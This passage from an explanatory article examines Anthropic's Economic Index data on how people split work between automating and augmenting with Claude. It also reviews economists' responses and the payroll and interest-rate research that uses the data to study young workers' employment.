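| December 2024 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

The September 2025 report was the first in which automation exceeded augmentation. Directive conversations rose by 12 percentage points but automation as a whole rose by only eight, so feedback loops must have become less common. The share of conversations about writing new code more than doubled, from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. This fits the decline in feedback loops, since people who get working code on the first attempt have no errors to report back.

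Appel and colleagues suggested that the models had improved, or that users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. Later evidence counts somewhat against the idea that experience leads people to delegate. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine work with Claude and much less likely to give it directive requests, according to Anthropic's March report. Appel and colleagues had also found less automation in countries with more use per person, after adjusting for the mix of tasks. But both findings compare different groups of people, so they don't show how individuals' habits change.

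The results also depend on which model labels the conversations. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, which classified 49% of the August conversations as automation. The older Sonnet 3.7, which had labelled the previous round, classified 45% of the same conversations that way. If the older model also left about 4% unclassified, augmentation would have been ahead at about 51%. The rise in directive use appeared with both models and across many occupational categories, but automation's first lead over augmentation probably depended on the choice of model.

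The same problem affects the four-point fall in automation between August and November, which was as large as the difference between the two classifiers. Anthropic had meanwhile switched to Sonnet 4.5 and expanded the sample to include subscribers to its more expensive Max plan. Anthropic considers the effects of changing models modest and suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still sees a longer-term trend towards automation, which the August figure overstated. In February 2026 augmentation edged up again, to 53% according to the trade news site PPC Land. The split on Claude.ai stayed so close to even over 14 months that it is hard to conclude much from changes of a few points.

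Business use through the API looks much more automated than use of Claude.ai. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API use as automation and 12% as augmentation. A company's software typically sends Claude a request and passes the answer to a customer or another program, without anyone refining it. But some of the contrast with Claude.ai comes from the form of the data. Each API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session, which makes iteration hard to recognise.

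By February 2026, automation in the API data had fallen sharply while augmentation had risen only slightly, so the share that fit none of the five patterns must have grown. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. The growth of Claude Code may have contributed, because it breaks a programming job into many small API calls, and a single call may not fit any pattern.

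Coding has moved from Claude.ai to the API, where Anthropic describes workflows as more automated. Someone who used to refine code in a chat may now hand the whole job to an agent, and the Claude.ai figures would not show that as more automation. People could therefore be delegating more work to Claude overall even though the split on the website is nearly even.

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". Many sessions are now long tasks for agents in Claude Code or Cowork, a similar product for other kinds of work. The report also describes the patterns slightly differently. Its example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the 2025 instructions, that would be task iteration, a form of augmentation, because the user is refining the output. If the classifier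 now follows the newer description, some conversations have moved from augmentation to automation without any change in what users do.

The product people choose also affects how much they delegate. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session with the same result has one human prompt. Anthropic found that the requests were similar. It rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on average. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The gap narrowed but remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same class of model. Agents can now work for hours on one instruction, and the directive pattern covers both a session like that and a request to translate a sentence.

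## What have economists made of the report and its open data?

Anthropic published the data behind the February 2025 report online for anyone to use. Economists' assessments of the paper itself were mostly brief, and the more substantial response has been research that they and others did with the data.

### What Anthropic released

The dataset, Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and AI models. The main file in the release of 10 February 2025 lists O\*NET tasks and each task's share of conversations. Other files contain the split between automation and augmentation, and the government's classification of occupations. Anthropic chose the MIT licence, which lets people copy, alter and sell the material as long as they keep the licence notice.

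Anthropic published totals but no conversations, although Axios reported on launch day, in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, that it was "publishing all its data". Tasks below the privacy minimum are missing, so outside researchers can't tell whether a missing task had 14 conversations or none. They also can't relabel conversations to check Claude's labels. They can run the check Fradkin wanted, with a higher minimum number of conversations per task, because a share of 0.01% corresponds to roughly 100 of the million conversations.

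The first release gave the split between automation and augmentation only for all conversations combined. Researchers asked for it by task and occupation, and Anthropic supplied it with its second report on 27 March 2025. The new figures came from a new sample of one million Free and Pro conversations from the 11 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched. Augmentation remained at 57%, though the share of learning conversations rose from about 23% to 28%.

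Automation did not account for most conversations in any occupational category. Augmentation made up close to 75% of conversations on community and social service tasks, while computing and production tasks were nearer to an even split. About 58% of conversations on copywriters' tasks were task iteration. Translators' tasks had one of the highest shares of directive conversations, since people often just want a document translated.

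The March release also grouped the same conversations into 630 clusters without using O\*NET, to catch uses that a list of job tasks might miss, such as help with household plumbing. By then, Anthropic had stopped screening conversations for relevance to work and had switched to a newer Claude model to label them. The task-level figures on automation therefore come from a later and broader sample than the February paper's, though researchers sometimes cite that paper for them.

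### First reactions

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, called the paper "very impressive" on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in February 2025. He quoted from the abstract but didn't explain his praise. In the same post he recommended a survey by Hartley and colleagues, in which 30.1% of American adults said they had used generative AI at work. Researchers can use a survey to count the people who use AI and the Claude data to see what they use it for.

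Two months later Cowen joined Anthropic's new Economic Advisory Council. Its other members included Oeindrila Dube, John Horton, Anton Korinek and John List, and Anthropic said the council would advise on expanding the research for the Index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*). Korinek said his role included giving feedback on Anthropic's economic assessments (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). Waters (2026), in *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, reports that Korinek was joining the company's economics research team while on leave from the University of Virginia.

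Handa and colleagues also thank several economists for comments on drafts, and Anthropic offers economists grants of $10,000 to $50,000 and advice on analysing Index data. Some of the economists best qualified to judge the Index now have ties to the company that produces it. These ties don't make Cowen's praise insincere, and he gave it before his appointment.

The most detailed early review came from Fradkin and Benzell on Justified Posteriors. Fradkin called the paper a proof of concept and said economics "under-provides" descriptive work like this. Benzell thought the data were a better guide than random guessing to where AI would create economic value, but should be taken with "giant grains of salt". He was also puzzled by the name, because an index is usually a single number and he couldn't tell which of the paper's many numbers was the index.

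Economists objected to the word "economic" and to calling a style of conversation "automation", and they also asked for more data. Fradkin wanted data from business customers, who do much of their work through the API, and a survey asking users whether they were using Claude for their jobs. Failing that, he suggested analysing the paying Pro users separately. Anthropic has since filled most of these gaps, adding API data in September 2025 and measures of success and purpose in January 2026.

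### The Stanford payroll study

Usage data can't show whether AI is affecting employment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They followed firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. ADP gives Brynjolfsson's Stanford lab financial support and may review the paper to protect confidential information.

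Their best-known result, in the version of August 2026, is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. To calculate this, they divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

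1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19

This figure relies on the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, not on Claude data. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so the study doesn't find widespread job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay changed little.

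Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Index to examine whether the way people use AI matters. For each occupation, they calculated the share of related Claude conversations that counted as automation. Suppose an occupation has two tasks, one with 300 conversations, 60% of them automation, and another with 100 conversations, 20% of them automation. The occupation's automation share is (180 + 20) / 400, or 50%. They did the same for augmentation, which they call complementary use, and matched the results to ADP's job titles using standard occupation codes. Their main results use the March 2025 release.

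They then estimated how employment growth varied with automation, augmentation and overall Claude use in a single regression, so each estimate holds the other two measures constant. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each share. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average occupation. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 10% level or better.

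| Age | Automation, March 2025 release | Automation, later releases | Augmentation, March 2025 release | Augmentation, later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | −8.4* | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | −4.1* | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4* | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5* | +1.4* |

Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people handed more of the work to Claude, and the relationship is weaker for older workers. The later columns pool three releases from September 2025 to spring 2026, which include API use, and show nearly the same result for automation. The ranking of occupations therefore seems more stable than the overall split between automation and augmentation on Claude.ai, which moved by several points over the period.

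The results for augmentation are weaker. In the March 2025 data, the occupations with the highest augmentation shares had some of the fastest growth in young workers' employment. In the later releases, the pattern is "mixed", and neither estimate for the youngest group is distinguishable from zero. The evidence linking augmentation to rising employment comes mainly from workers over 40.

The Claude data also postdate much of the change they are supposed to explain. An employer who stopped hiring junior staff in 2023 wasn't responding to conversations from 2025. The conversations can still indicate which kinds of work are suited to delegation, even if many of the users worked in other occupations.

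Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators", not causal estimates, and identify several weaknesses. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, but the gap shrinks to 9 points when they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. That might mean something other than AI was hurting graduates, or that AI was affecting them because it can do much of what they learned in college.

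From 2022 to 2024, the shortfall was also much larger in ADP's data (13.2 points) than in the American Community Survey, a large government survey (2.2 points). The survey's figure is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree most on education, health and public administration. So the 19% figure may not hold for the whole economy, though the direction of the change in white-collar industries is better established.

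### Was it AI or interest rates?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the decline began too early for AI to be its main cause. They used the same exposure ratings with data on more than 238 million online job advertisements, and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and OpenAI didn't release a version for large companies until August 2023. But the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, industries the economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

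They also explain how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with this, advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

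Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found similar timing in unemployment insurance records. The risk of claiming unemployment benefits in the most exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. Once their model allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, exposure after the launch added almost no explanatory power. They report that the pattern also holds when they measure exposure with Anthropic's Claude usage data. Frank is affiliated with a Microsoft institute and with the Stanford lab that produced the payroll study.

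Unemployment claims, however, can miss the people the payroll study focused on, because graduates who have never had a job often can't claim. Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts months before ChatGPT's release. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem for graduates.

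Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the objection about interest rates by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to rates. This barely changes their estimate, although they acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. They also agree that exposed occupations were losing ground before ChatGPT, but attribute this to the end of a pandemic boom. By November 2022, those occupations had returned to roughly the relative position they held in 2018 and 2019. Young workers' employment in them then fell behind by about another 17 percentage points, and kept falling after interest rates had peaked.

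The critics explain the start of the decline well, but their explanation for why it continued into 2026 is weaker. Interest rates also don't obviously explain why young workers did worst in the occupations where Claude users delegate most. The automation measure may partly reflect the slump in software hiring, since computing tasks have relatively high automation shares. Removing computer occupations hardly changes the payroll study's main estimate, but that check used the exposure ratings, not the Claude data.

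Differences between states provide some further evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used state-level Index data to group states by Claude use relative to the size of their labour force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the highest use. That would be expected if AI were responsible, but these states may differ in other ways, such as the size of their technology industries. Frank and colleagues argue that settling the question would require data linking workers to their employers' actual adoption of AI.

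### Other measures built on the data

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combined usage with exposure ratings in 2026 to create "observed exposure", a measure of how much of an occupation's work people are already doing with Claude. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out its formula, which in words is:

task score = enough use (0 or 1) × rated feasible (0 or 1) × automation factor (0.5 to 1)

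A task has enough use if it appears at least 100 times in Claude's work traffic, and it counts as feasible if Eloundou and colleagues gave it an exposure rating of at least 0.5. The automation factor gives more weight to delegated work. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by Claude's estimate of how long each task takes. For example, if a task that fills half the week passes both tests and has an automation factor of 0.8, and all the other tasks fail, the occupation scores 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

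Mouchel and colleagues point out that this measure of behaviour depends partly on the forecast that researchers might use it to test. If Eloundou and colleagues rated a task as unexposed, it scores zero however often people use Claude for it. A zero might also mean that AI can't help with the task, or that people use another product for it, as lawyers often do. Only 7.6% of the tasks in their comparison had a score above zero.

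They built an alternative by having seven openly available AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, then weighting the models' ratings to match Claude usage as closely as possible. The weighting shifted exposure towards better-paid occupations. It also tied the results to one company's users, so they published a version without it.

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used the task shares to argue that tests of AI models neglect much of what people use them for, but they misread the data. They wrote that the dataset covered more than four million prompts and that the 100 most common tasks, which made up just over half of all use, represented "over two million". The task shares come from one million conversations, so half is about 500,000 conversations, each of which can contain many prompts.

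This mistake is easy to make because the abstract of the February 2025 report gives only the larger figure. Other readers avoided it. Pasricha (2025), for example, gives the figure as around one million in *Analyzing Job Automation and Augmentation*, a short notice for the Center for Data Innovation. The error overstates the amount of evidence but doesn't change the percentages on which Miller and Tang base their argument. Their count of 35,014 "unique tasks" is more worrying, because O\*NET has fewer than 20,000. If the extra tasks are duplicated rows, they may have distorted the percentages.
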